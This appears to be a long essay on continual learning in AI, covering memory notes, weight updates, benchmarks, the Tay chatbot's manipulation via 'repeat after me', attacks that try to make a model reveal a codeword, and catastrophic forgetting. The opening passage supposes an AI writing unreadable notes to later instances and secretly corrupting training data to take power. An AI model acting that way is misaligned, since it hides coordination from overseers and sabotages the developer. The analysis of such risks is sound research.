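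Mallen imagines an AI system that, in a few contexts, dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it makes some trivial adjustment. Occasionally it writes a striking note in a memory bank that people can't read, urging later instances to care about AI welfare. Some of those instances adopt the concern and write their own notes. Over time, the concern might become strong enough to motivate an attempt to take power over the company, for example by secretly corrupting the data for future models. Mallen adds that the original concern might be justified.

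A simple formula shows what the argument needs. While a value is rare, its share of instances changes roughly as

p(t+1) = R p(t)

where p(t) is the share that hold the value in round t, and R is the average number of instances in the next round that hold it because of each present holder. With R at 1.2, a value held by one instance in 10,000 would reach one in 100 after about 25 rounds. With R at 0.8, it would die out. Mallen's claim is that influence-seeking values tend to have a higher R, because their holders try to raise it. But the holders also need access to a shared channel, and the instances that read their notes have to be persuaded. Mallen calls the risk speculative and had seen no clear concrete examples of it when he wrote.

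Weight updates aren't always a good way for an instance to pass messages to its successors. If an update rewards answers that people rate highly, the raters decide what the model learns. Training the model to remember its past conversations and documents would work much better. Averaging would also dilute a rare value, just as it dilutes a rare lesson. But a single note in a shared memory bank could reach every instance that searches for the subject.

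The three routes could also reinforce one another. An agent might learn a bad tendency from one kind of deployment task, reflection might turn that tendency into a general goal that outlasts the task, and shared memory might pass the goal on. Each step is plausible, but the researchers who propose the sequence have not observed all of it.

### Limiting how far the system can move

A developer could limit how much any of these processes changes a system by restricting how far the weights move from the checkpoint it tested, or by returning to that checkpoint at intervals. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Ngo thinks distance between sets of weights is probably a poor guide, because a small change could leave most goals in place and still alter which are ends and which are means. Text is easier to inspect than weights, but an agent whose acquired personality is stored in a few files could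 copy it elsewhere without stealing any weights.

Limiting weight updates may also make a system less capable. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that limited, readable updates may be enough for most jobs, while the hardest research may need weights that can change without a fixed limit. According to the essay, companies could plausibly use such systems mainly in their own laboratories and sell tested snapshots to the public. Customers would then have a fixed model again, and any change of goals would happen first in the system doing the company's most important research.

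## The view that fixed weights and written memory are enough

Some writers on AI think a fixed model is not a serious limitation. They expect an assistant that keeps good notes, and can read many of them at once, to do nearly everything people want from a system that learns on the job. Its character would stay steady because its weights didn't change, and its memories would be stored in the notes. The developer could test one checkpoint thoroughly, and customers could open the files containing what the assistant had learned about them.

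### Lambert's reply to Patel

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. Lambert thinks Patel's complaint that models don't learn on the job holds machines to a human standard for no good reason. He argues that models reason and that systems built on them will learn continually, both in ways that differ from how people do. He compares the industry to engineers who have given up on building a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' aircraft into a 737. He says that human work requires a lot of context, and that models pick up context quickly. He already found ChatGPT's memory far more useful than before, and he expected such features to start to seem magical with the models of the next 18 months.

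Some readers replied that files and databases only work around the problem, because the model still can't absorb yesterday's conversation. In the comments on Interconnects, Lambert answered that more context, computing power and tools would produce the same behaviour, so nobody needs to update the weights. Another reader raised the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that general methods which scale with computing power eventually beat methods that build in researchers' knowledge. Lambert accepted that his proposal goes against this lesson in the long run, and that a system like Patel's would be a better AI, but he doubted that this matters if such a system is 20 years away. So he and Patel disagree mainly about how much the workaround can achieve in the meantime.

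### Writing, selecting, reading and compressing

In the workaround that *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes, a model finishes each job by writing short notes on facts such as which language the company prefers or where it keeps its documentation. The software puts these notes into the context window of every later instance. The model also writes a long record of what it did and learned, which later instances can read from disk when they need it. Writing good notes is hard because the model has to work out what information a fresh instance will lack, and how that instance will interpret a few words without the conversation behind them.

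Products already use forms of written memory. ChatGPT and Claude keep notes on their users between chats, and coding agents read an instruction file at the start of each session and look up further documents as they work. When a session outgrows the context window, many agents write a summary and continue from it, a step known as compaction.

The software also needs a way to choose which notes to include. The simplest is to paste in all of them as a list. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) compares this with adding instructions on how to use the notes, and with including only those whose similarity to the request passes a threshold. A similarity search can miss relevant notes. If the firm's trainers ask for a quiz on expense claims, the search will probably find the £40 rule, because both are about expenses. It could easily miss the note asking for short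 sentences, which applies to everything the trainers commission but has nothing to do with expenses.

A memory store that keeps growing eventually has to be compressed. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a finding by Zahn and Chana that compaction destroyed 60% of the facts in a model's context and silently dropped constraints on its behaviour. Losing constraints may be worse than losing facts, since an assistant could remember a project but forget that it must not email the client. Rewriting notes can also distort the lessons in them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, in which an agent's note recommended a lighter, fire source or oven for tasks that involve changing the state of a substance, even though many of those tasks call for cooling or freezing. Other notes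 became too specific to reuse or too vague to act on.

The main advantage of written memory is that people can correct it. If the firm raises its limit from £40 to £45, an administrator can edit one line, and every instance that reads the note will have the new figure. The administrator can also see who added the rule, if the software records it, and restore an earlier version if the edit was wrong. Deleting a note may not remove all of its contents, because some may survive in a summary or another note derived from it, but people can search those texts too.

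*Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training models to do the writing better. A model would finish a task and write its notes, and then fresh instances would use those notes on further tasks. In simplified form, the reward would be

R = (1/K) [S(1) + S(2) + … + S(K)] − λ|m|

where S(k) is the score on the k-th task, |m| is the length of the notes and λ sets the penalty for length. The essay would make about 89% of the further tasks similar to the first and 10% quite different, with 1% exact repeats. The different tasks matter most for an assistant with several jobs, since they would teach the model to leave a note alone when it doesn't apply. Nobody had tested the scheme when the essay appeared.

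### How much experience fits in a window

Suppose that a person at work reads or thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day. Then

40,000 × 30 = 1.2 million tokens in a month

40,000 × 365 × 3 ≈ 44 million tokens in three years

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a window of a million tokens, which Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* equates to ten copies of the first Harry Potter book. The newsletter Pathways AI still used a million tokens as its yardstick in the second half of 2026. A window of that size would hold 25 days of such experience, and three years would need one 44 times as large. Epoch AI reported that context lengths had been growing 30-fold a year, which would close the gap in little more than a year, but the unchanged yardstick suggests that growth has since been much slower. Cost is one reason. Google had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token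 window but chose not to release it because it was expensive to run.

The daily figure is uncertain. Epoch AI allows 30,000 tokens for reading and another 60,000 for six hours of thought at the speed of speech, and rounds the total up to 100,000 a day, or about 35 million a year. If the assistant has to learn from a screen instead, taking two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each, it would use a million tokens in about half an hour. An eight-hour day would take 14.4 million tokens, 360 times the original estimate.

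*Prosaic Continual Learning* avoids the problem by keeping only notes from past tasks in the window. It reserves half of a million-token window for the current task and leaves the other half for memory. With ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of notes from each, the space would last 50 days. The essay suggests that by then the developer will have released a new model that can compress the old notes and perhaps read a longer window. With more careful note-taking that added only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last well over a year. The essay also argues that if models came out every day or every hour, the process would be hard to distinguish from continuous weight updates.

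These estimates are for one instance. If a thousand instances each took in 40,000 tokens a day, the daily total would be 40 million, almost as much as one worker would take in over three years. No commercially available context window could hold that, so instances can share a global context only if something selects what each of them reads. Weight updates would avoid this limit, because a model's size doesn't depend on how many copies contribute to it.

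### Why a note in the window may not help

A model can have the right text in its prompt and still do the task badly. Tablan and colleagues report that leading models succeeded about 25% of the time on customer-service tasks for a simulated bank when they had to search some 700 interconnected policy documents. When the prompt already contained the relevant documents, the best models reached only about 40%. Some of the remaining failures may come from handling the customer or the bank's software, but finding the right documents clearly wasn't the only difficulty. A real firm's rules also depend on one another, as the simulated bank's do.

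Models can use unfamiliar material in a prompt without any change to their weights. *CL-bench* (2026) tests models on tasks whose solutions depend on new or obscure knowledge supplied in the prompt. Without that material, GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved 0.9% of 1,000 tasks. Its successes with the material therefore came almost entirely from reading it.

Performance can also get worse over a long session. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business, models sometimes start making bad decisions and lose large sums well before their context windows are full. According to Epoch AI, models can also keep returning to earlier mistakes in a conversation until the user gives up and starts a new one. A system that carried years of its own history could have the same problem on a larger scale, though training on long tasks may reduce it.

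Models also use notes when they shouldn't. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) compared people and models on requests where the right choice was to ignore a stored preference. In one configuration, people did so 86% of the time and the models only 6% to 38%, even though their prompts told them to judge whether each memory applied. One model had notes that its user liked reunions and lively occasions, and when asked for a present for a cat, its suggestions leaned towards party gifts.

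Search is part of the problem. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieved notes even when no stored note was relevant, and that models then gave them too much attention. But better search can't fix everything, because some notes are on the same subject as the request and still shouldn't affect the answer. *AlpsBench* (2026) found that memory improved some aspects of personalised answers and harmed others. Models sometimes mistook a hypothetical or invented detail for a fact about the user.

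A model can also write down things about a user that it never learned. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), 12 models made claims about invented users from limited evidence, and 35% to 49% of each model's personalised claims went beyond that evidence. The rate was 27% for concrete tasks, such as choosing a gift, and 59% for imaginative ones, such as describing the user's flat. If the software saves such a guess as a memory, later instances will read it as a fact.

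Supporters expect these faults to shrink. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that newer models use memory more sensibly, and that Claude ignored an irrelevant note about apples which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always mentioned. But Pathways AI complains that Claude's memory system leads it to end an answer about fruit flies by relating them to the user's job search. General progress may not be enough, because *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* found that more capable base models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences in one of its settings.

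The same habit can help an assistant with several jobs. One consultant who commented on Interconnects keeps the files for more than ten projects in a single repository, with ten or more instances of the coding agent Claude Code open on them. He is sometimes amazed when an instance connects the current project with an unrelated one. He also calls polluted context his worst enemy. For example, an email about a project worth 100,000 can lead the model to conclude that he has 100,000. This is one user's account, but it shows that written context shared across projects can already help a model connect them, and that a careless note can mislead it.

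### Skill that is hard to write down

Another commenter on Interconnects compares a model with current memory features to an amnesiac who relies on a very long diary. People retain a great deal that they never put into words, and a diary doesn't make its owner more skilled. A third reader compares a biology student with the same person ten years later, near the end of a doctorate. The older student knows more facts, but has also become better at choosing problems and at learning.

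Researchers call this tacit knowledge. Pathways AI cites a long literature in which even structured interviews with experts usually fail to get most of it into text. If the firm's best accountant senses that a claim is suspicious but can't say why, no one can write the note. Weight updates could in principle pick up such a pattern from hundreds of her decisions. Pathways AI therefore expects companies to want regular updates for each user, team or organisation, though it lists reliable feedback and forgetting as unsolved problems.

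Epoch AI accepts part of the objection but thinks very long context windows could weaken it. With enough room, the software could keep the record of the work itself instead of a summary, and the model could study the accountant's decisions directly. The model could also use idle hours to look for connections in what it had recently seen. Alternatively, the system could store what the model has read as a learned cache, a set of numbers that stands in for text inside the model and can hold more detail than a summary. That would lose much of the appeal of written memory, since an administrator couldn't read a cache any more easily than a weight update.

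A more radical objection appears in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. It treats learning from context as a form of Bayesian inference, in which evidence D changes the probability of a hypothesis h:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / P(D)

If a model gives a hypothesis h a prior probability P(h) of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. A model that can't represent the right idea will therefore never reach it by reading, however long its context window. This objection applies more to jobs that involve new ideas. Expense policies and house styles combine concepts that any large model already has. A scientific field that didn't exist when the model was trained might require concepts the model lacks, so the objection is much stronger there. Even then, nightly updates on a few days of work might not supply the missing idea.

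### A banking agent that learned from notes

Tablan and colleagues tested how much notes alone could improve an agent with fixed weights. They used 97 tasks from the simulated bank, in which another model plays the customer and the agent must look up the bank's policies and make the right changes to a database. A task succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The agent attempted every task once in each of four rounds.

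The researchers tested three versions of the agent. The baseline could search the policy documents but kept nothing from one attempt to the next. The second was told after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and wrote a rule from that alone. The third also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Both learning agents saved one rule per conversation, describing a situation and what to do in it, and later decided for themselves when to search the rules. They could save a rule only after the conversation had ended, so that they wouldn't record a confident mistake in the middle of a task.

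| Notes available to the agent | Mistral Large: success rate (tasks solved at least once) | Claude Sonnet 5: success rate (tasks solved at least once) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% (13) | 24.8% (40) |
| Own lessons from success or failure | 10.3% (16) | Not tested |
| Own lessons from corrections | 17.0% (32) | 39.7% (62) |
| The other model's finished notes | 28.9% (51) | 31.4% (46) |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round, which it started with an empty store, and 23 in the fourth. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. But the notes didn't make success reliable. After Mistral Large had solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude Sonnet 5. When Mistral Large learned from verdicts alone, it repeated 88% of its successes, but it had far fewer to repeat.

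The last row of the table bears on identity because it shows that two models from different companies, with different characters, could use each other's experience. Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes than it did even in the fourth round with its own. A firm could therefore change models and keep much of what the old one had learned. Pathways AI sees this as a reason for companies to prefer one written store that Claude and ChatGPT can both read. But a firm that changed models would still get the new model's manner and judgement.

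The experiment provides much less evidence about whether lessons carry over from one kind of work to another. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the learning agents did no better in that round than the baseline. Nearly all the gain came from repeating the same task. Tablan and colleagues think this is because the tasks are largely independent, each with its own rule. They did not test unseen types of task. They argue that the agent wasn't merely storing answers, because the simulated customer behaved a little differently each time and the notes helped a second model. However, the correction gave the agent the exact solution to a task it was about to repeat.

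Real feedback would also be less reliable than the benchmark's, which was always correct. The researchers, who work for the company that makes the memory software, ran each condition once and in one field. The results are good evidence that notes help when situations recur and someone can say what the right action was, which may well be true of the accounts team's expenses questions.

### A defender that learned through its weights

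Notes failed almost completely on a different kind of task. Fallah and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, rules such as never revealing a codeword and always writing in formal English. Another model tried to make it break one of them. The attacker had up to three attempts per scenario and adjusted its approach based on the results of earlier attempts. Before any learning, Qwen3-8B resisted in 27.2% of scenarios.

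The defender faced 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20. One version kept a record of earlier attacks and verdicts in its prompt. The others trained an adapter as they went, using three reinforcement-learning methods. The strongest of these was SDPO, which is closely related to the method Kleine Buening and colleagues used to learn from users' complaints. In the table, "unseen scenarios" means the average success rate on blocks the defender had not yet reached.

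| Method | Unseen scenarios | Forgetting (percentage points) | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| Weight updates, PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Weight updates, REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| Weight updates, SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The figures are averages over nine runs. The record in the prompt did not clearly help the defender, while SDPO more than doubled its success rate on unseen scenarios. Fallah and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between the two sides. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, and a list of past successes helps it find another. The defender has to obey every rule at once, and each scenario combines the rules in a new way, so examples of old attacks help little. Defending looks like a skill that a model acquires by practice, as the tacit-knowledge objection would predict.

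It was also a weak form of written memory. The prompt could hold only 20,000 tokens, and the software dropped the oldest entries when the prompt was full. Unlike Tablan and colleagues, Fallah and colleagues did not distill the attacks into general rules or let the model search for the relevant ones. Deleted entries may explain some of the forgetting in that version. A larger model with a million-token window and better notes might have done much better. Fallah and colleagues have also not yet tried other model families.

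Weight updates were also fragile. Results depended heavily on how many updates could reuse an old example. When the researchers raised the limit from 25 to 50, training with REINFORCE++ collapsed, while SDPO improved. They also measured forgetting only on earlier blocks of the same task, so they would not have detected it if a defender had kept its resistance to attacks but become worse at bookkeeping.

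## Tay and other chatbots that learned from the public

The model that Fallah and colleagues trained faced an attacker in every scenario, but a separate check supplied the rewards, so the attacker didn't decide what the model learned. A chatbot that learns from the public lacks that protection, because it learns from the same people who talk to it, and some of them want it to learn the wrong things. The standard example is Tay, which Microsoft released in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it posted racist and antisemitic messages. It isn't clear that users changed Tay's weights at all, and much of what it posted has a simpler explanation, but writers often cite it as proof that the public will corrupt any system that learns in use.

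### One day in March 2016

Microsoft's research and Bing teams built Tay to study "conversational understanding" and gave it the manner of a 19-year-old American girl. According to its website, reproduced in Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, Tay would get smarter the more you chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". Walker (2016) quotes a developer who similarly described Tay as learning to speak to each person more appropriately. A chatbot could personalize its replies in this way by keeping notes on each user, without any change to its weights.

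Microsoft described Tay's pre-release training data only in general terms. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) quotes the company's website, which mentioned "relevant public data" that had been "modeled, cleaned, and filtered". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that professional comedians also wrote some material for Tay.

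Tay posted its first tweet, a "hello world" greeting, at 8:14 am on 23 March. It also answered people on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. At about 2 pm Eastern time, someone posted about Tay on /pol/, a section of the message board 4chan where many users enjoyed provoking strangers. Users there began sending Tay messages about Hitler and other topics popular on the board, and posted screenshots of the replies. Timestamps suggest that almost six hours passed before one of them published a much easier way to get offensive replies, which was to tell Tay "repeat after me" and then type the offensive sentence.

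Tay posted a goodnight message shortly after midnight and stopped tweeting. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that it had sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute. Microsoft deleted many of the worst. Know Your Meme reports that the company had started changing how Tay learned before it shut the account down, so the later tweets may have come from an altered system.

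On 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that his team had built in a lot of filtering, studied how varied groups of users got on with Tay and tested it under many conditions, but that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability the team had overlooked. Lee took full responsibility for the oversight but didn't say what the vulnerability was. He said Tay would come back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

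Tay came back five days later. Microsoft said it had activated the account by mistake during testing, Digital Trends reports. The account sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, many of them telling users that they were too fast and should take a rest, before Microsoft switched it off again. The repeated message looks like a stock reply to heavy traffic, and it does not show whether Tay had kept anything from its first day.

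### Four ways to produce the same tweet

An offensive tweet could have come about in several ways, and they differ in what, if anything, had changed inside the system.

| Explanation | What changed after release | What we should then see |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Nothing | The user's own words, straight after the command |
| Reuse | A store of users' phrases | Earlier users' wording, whole or in pieces, in replies to other people |
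| Retraining | The weights | New sentences with the abusers' slant, including on subjects they hadn't raised |
| Old data | Nothing | Offensive replies from the start, resembling posts from before the release |

If Tay only repeated text on command, it learned nothing from the abuse, and removing that command would have fixed the problem. If it stored users' phrases and reused them, it retained something, but engineers could have deleted the phrases. Tay would be a case of online weight updates only if its model was retrained on users' messages, which is harder to reverse.

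### What the surviving examples fit

Many of Tay's most notorious tweets repeated text that users had dictated with a "repeat after me" command. The Verge reached a similar conclusion after searching through Tay's tweets. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows a user trying to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay. Tay first declined to comment on the subject, but posted the remark after the user gave the command. A reader who saw only a screenshot of the last message would not know that the user had dictated it.

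Users similarly abused another built-in feature. Tay could circle a face in a photograph and caption it, so people sent it pictures of Hitler. Software that writes joking captions for any face it detects can produce a flattering one for Hitler without any hostile training.

Davi Ottenheimer went further in *Repeat After Me*, writing that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation almost always caused the offensive ones. He blamed a back door that Microsoft had left open and thought learning played no part. His claim is hard to check because he published only a small sample, which he described as non-random, and didn't explain how he had counted. But he usefully suggested that readers ask for the whole thread whenever somebody cited an objectionable tweet.

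The public doesn't know whether Microsoft built the "repeat after me" command into Tay or Tay picked it up some other way, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, suggested in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) that Microsoft had borrowed rules from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot that works from hand-written patterns. The evidence for this is weak. One published set of ALICE rules includes entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this", but when Thomas tried a live copy of ALICE, it repeated his words only after "repeat this" and answered "repeat after me" with three dots.

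Echoing can't explain all of Tay's offensive replies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The conversation had been ordinary until then, and nobody had told Tay to repeat anything. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay claimed that it was made up, again without being told what to repeat.

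The Gervais reply alone can't show that Tay had internalised the trolls' language, though IEEE Spectrum treats it as proof. If an earlier user had typed the sentence to Tay, Tay would have been reusing it. If the sentence had appeared on Twitter in 2015, that would suggest it came from old data. If nobody had written it before, it would show that Tay could compose or splice text, but the model might already have been able to do that on the morning of its release. To show retraining, Microsoft would have had to ask the 8 am and midnight checkpoints the same question many times each and find that the answers had changed.

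Tay's contradictions are slightly more informative. Within 15 hours it called feminism a cult and a cancer, and also wrote that it loved feminism. When people sent it only the name "Bruce Jenner", it once praised Caitlyn Jenner as a hero and once insulted her for being transgender. The Verge established that nobody had asked Tay to repeat either reply. We would expect such replies if the system matched a name to stored remarks by different people, whether from that day's users or from older posts. A retrained model could also behave this way if its training data contained both opinions. But the replies don't move steadily towards the abusers' views, which would have been the clearest sign that their messages were changing the weights.

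Several people outside Microsoft thought reuse was the most likely mechanism. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Tay recorded, sliced and reassembled strings of words, and he was reluctant to call that learning. An anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on an early version described it as a search engine. No published code confirms either description. Know Your Meme reports that Tay brought up the board's themes with people who hadn't mentioned them, which reuse would explain if the phrases came from that day's messages.

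Smerity argued instead in *TayAndYou* that Tay was toxic before it was released, and reported that many of its notable replies nearly repeated older tweets. If so, Microsoft's filters had failed before anyone attacked the system. This explanation fits the Gervais and Jenner replies as well as reuse does. It fits less well with any rise in unprompted abuse over the day, but nobody outside Microsoft can measure such a rise from the screenshots, because people mostly saved the shocking replies.

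There is therefore good evidence that many of the worst tweets were echoes, and some mixture of reuse and old data could explain the rest. Retraining is still possible, but it isn't needed to explain any of the famous examples.

Microsoft never published Tay's logs or explained whether the chatbot's weights had changed after release, how often, or on which messages. It declined to tell NPR (2016) how it had written Tay's algorithm, and its public statements implied different explanations. In one, which The Verge reprinted, the company said that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns", which suggests that users had changed the system. In another, given to eWeek for *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like misuse of a feature. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist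 jerk* reported at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned from its abusers, and it is still unclear.

### Why XiaoIce did not go the same way

Microsoft had good reason to expect a better result. It had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014, and Lee said about 40 million people used it. Users confided in it about broken hearts and lost jobs. Lee presented Tay as a test of whether such a system would be as popular in a very different culture.

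Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes an explanation from Peter Bright's post-mortem in Ars Technica. China's censors removed forbidden messages from social media, and users who posted them risked losing their accounts. Nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre, for instance, because the messages would have disappeared. Bright offered this as an intuition and said that Microsoft's researchers were probably still trying to work out the reason.

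Censorship could have protected XiaoIce in two ways. It would keep some abuse out of anything the chatbot learned from, and it would discourage people from asking for offensive replies, which would protect even a chatbot that didn't learn from its users. XiaoIce's better record therefore doesn't help us determine how Tay learned. The two chatbots also differed in language and audience, and many of XiaoIce's conversations were private exchanges about people's lives, while Tay's offensive tweets were public and users could show them off.

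Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, ran on social networks from 2016 to 2019. According to IEEE Spectrum, Zo shut down discussion of politics, religion and other contentious subjects, and left the conversation if a user kept pressing. Its designers had made it safer by restricting what it could talk about, but they hadn't shown that it could learn safely from hostile users.

### Chatbots built from other people's conversations

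Cleverbot is a clearer example of reuse. The British programmer Rollo Carpenter put it online in 1997, and it has learned from visitors ever since by saving what they type. In its classic form, it looks for past conversations that resemble the current one and returns something a person once said at a similar point. If visitors have answered "How are you?" with "Fine, thanks", Cleverbot can give the same reply, with no weights to update.

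This method gives Cleverbot a very long memory but hardly any character. Each reply can sound human, but the conversation as a whole sounds like several people taking turns. Cleverbot may claim to be a man in one line and a woman in the next, because different people wrote the two replies. In 2011, researchers at Cornell University connected two copies of it to each other, and one soon said it was a unicorn.

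Anthony Garvan's 2014 game *Bot or Not?* also used a chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public. Players talked to a partner and guessed whether it was a person or a machine. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* reports that problems began after the game became popular on Reddit. Garvan later wrote that the internet had made his bot racist, as it had Microsoft's. Players didn't need a special command to influence the bot, because it learned from ordinary play.

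In a 2016 discussion of Tay, the developer of another small chatbot described something similar. The chatbot became casually racist within a day or two of its launch, and the developer used the logs to trace this to one vitriolic person. The developer left it running, and after several months of talking to other people it made racist remarks much less often, but hadn't stopped entirely. This is one anonymous account, but it describes a change that lasted beyond a single conversation and then weakened as other material accumulated.

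Many reporters in South Korea compared the chatbot Lee Luda to Tay, although Lee Luda's faults came from a different source. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people used it in about three weeks. Some users tried to draw it into sexual or hateful conversations, and it made hostile remarks about lesbians and disabled people. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021.

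South Korea's privacy regulator later investigated how Scatter Lab had built Luda. The company had trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages that some 600,000 people had sent on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, and given to its earlier apps. Luda selected its replies from roughly 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, partly because the people who wrote the messages hadn't properly agreed to this use.

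Luda's problems therefore came mainly from old data. Blocking the users who provoked it would have left the same sentences in the store. A sentence copied from a private conversation can also include a name or an address, and several of Luda's replies reportedly did.

### Learning from helpers and ignoring trolls

Shortly after Tay's withdrawal, Hammond listed the obvious repairs. Microsoft could give Tay a list of forbidden words, limit how much it learned from any one user, keep newly learned material out of public tweets, or have a person approve its posts. He thought these all missed the main fault, that Tay couldn't tell when someone was trying to manipulate it. He suggested that Tay call out such users and name its source whenever it repeated a newly learned "fact".

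In August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, to adults in the United States. It could search the internet and keep a long-term memory of a conversation. Users could mark each reply as good or bad and give a reason. Within days, reporters had obtained false claims about the 2020 election and antisemitic conspiracy theories from it. Its weights stayed fixed during these conversations, so it wasn't learning from the reporters as they typed. Meta collected conversations and ratings from people who had agreed to share them, for later training.

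*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2022) examines how to use such data when it comes from both helpers and trolls. Its benchmark, SafetyMix, tests whether a model can still learn to distinguish safe from toxic language when some users deliberately supply misleading examples. The researchers varied how the trolls behaved and compared methods that judge each example separately with methods that judge each user by all of that user's examples.

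The methods that judged users worked best across a range of settings. A simple calculation shows why they might. Suppose a filter classifies a single message correctly 70% of the time, and each user sends 21 messages. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over those messages identifies the user correctly about 97% of the time. In simplified form, the training loss is then

L = Σ w(u) ℓ(u, i)

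where ℓ(u, i) is the loss on example i from user u, and w(u) is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far the developer trusts that user. With w(u) at 0, a troll's messages have no effect on the weights, even the ones that look harmless. The researchers found similar results on conversations from a deployed chatbot.

Trust scores matter because abusive users can be much more active than the rest. If 1% of users send 100 messages each and the others send one, that 1% will write just over half of the messages. A plain average over messages would give them more weight than everyone else combined.

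In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues applied these ideas to data from BlenderBot 3's public release. They trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations and feedback from willing users, while trying to keep it from learning from people who wanted to trick it. People preferred the new version in conversation, and it gave safer responses to difficult prompts. This is stronger evidence than Tay that a model can improve by learning from the public, because the researchers could compare checkpoints from before and after the training. They also updated the model offline, with time to inspect the changes, rather than continuously.

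An attacker could still defeat a trust score by behaving well for months or by opening a new account for each attack. Trust scores can also discount honest people whose feedback is unusual. If a firm's only tax specialist keeps correcting an answer that everyone else accepts, a filter based on agreement between users may classify her as a troll. Attackers can also abuse the ratings used to train more recent models, and a false thumbs-up may be harder to spot than a slur.

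### Why a corrupted chatbot is not yet a corrupted agent

These cases give good reason to check what strangers send before letting a system learn from it. Garvan's game and the small chatbot that one user corrupted are more direct evidence for this than Tay is, because their developers attributed the change to what people had taught the systems. The same danger exists when a system only stores phrases and never updates its weights. A chatbot can also be offensive on its first day if nobody has cleaned its original data.

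These chatbots provide much less evidence about whether learning would produce a system with one lasting identity. Tay was online for only 16 hours, so nobody could test whether it could still use a first-day lesson a month later. It ran on several services, but no one published a test of whether what users taught it on Kik affected its replies on Twitter. Cleverbot has kept its users' words for decades, yet its replies still come from many incompatible characters.

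Offensive opinions aren't goals, either. None of these chatbots had a long task to finish or a reason to plan its replies around later actions. A tweet praising Hitler answered the message before it, and another message about the same subject could produce the opposite answer. Tay's only job was to keep people chatting, so nobody could check whether it had picked up a goal that would carry over to other jobs.

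The setting was also unusual, because most people who correct a firm's assistant want it to work, and the firm knows who they are. For a firm, sincere mistakes may therefore be a greater problem than sabotage. If the accounts team wrongly tells the assistant that the £40 limit applies to hotel bills, a filter for trolls will let the message through because it is polite and the sender has an excellent record.

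## Whether new learning overwrites old knowledge

Training on honest, correct feedback can also do damage. When a neural network learns something new, it often gets worse at what it learned before, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, in networks far smaller than today's. The firm's assistant could therefore lose the £40 rule after a month of good feedback from the programmers, even though nobody had contradicted the rule.

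### Interference in a single weight

The smallest example has one weight, w, and two tasks. The loss on task A is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. The loss on task B is (w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. Suppose the network has learned task A, so w = 1, and then trains only on B with a learning rate of 0.25. The gradient of B's loss is 2(w + 1), so each step halves the distance between w and −1.

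| Steps on B | w | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 3.06 | 0.06 |

The update doesn't depend on A, so the damage is a side effect of learning B. Training on both tasks at once doesn't solve the problem. The sum of the two losses is smallest at w = 0, where each loss is 1, and more data from either task wouldn't lower that minimum.

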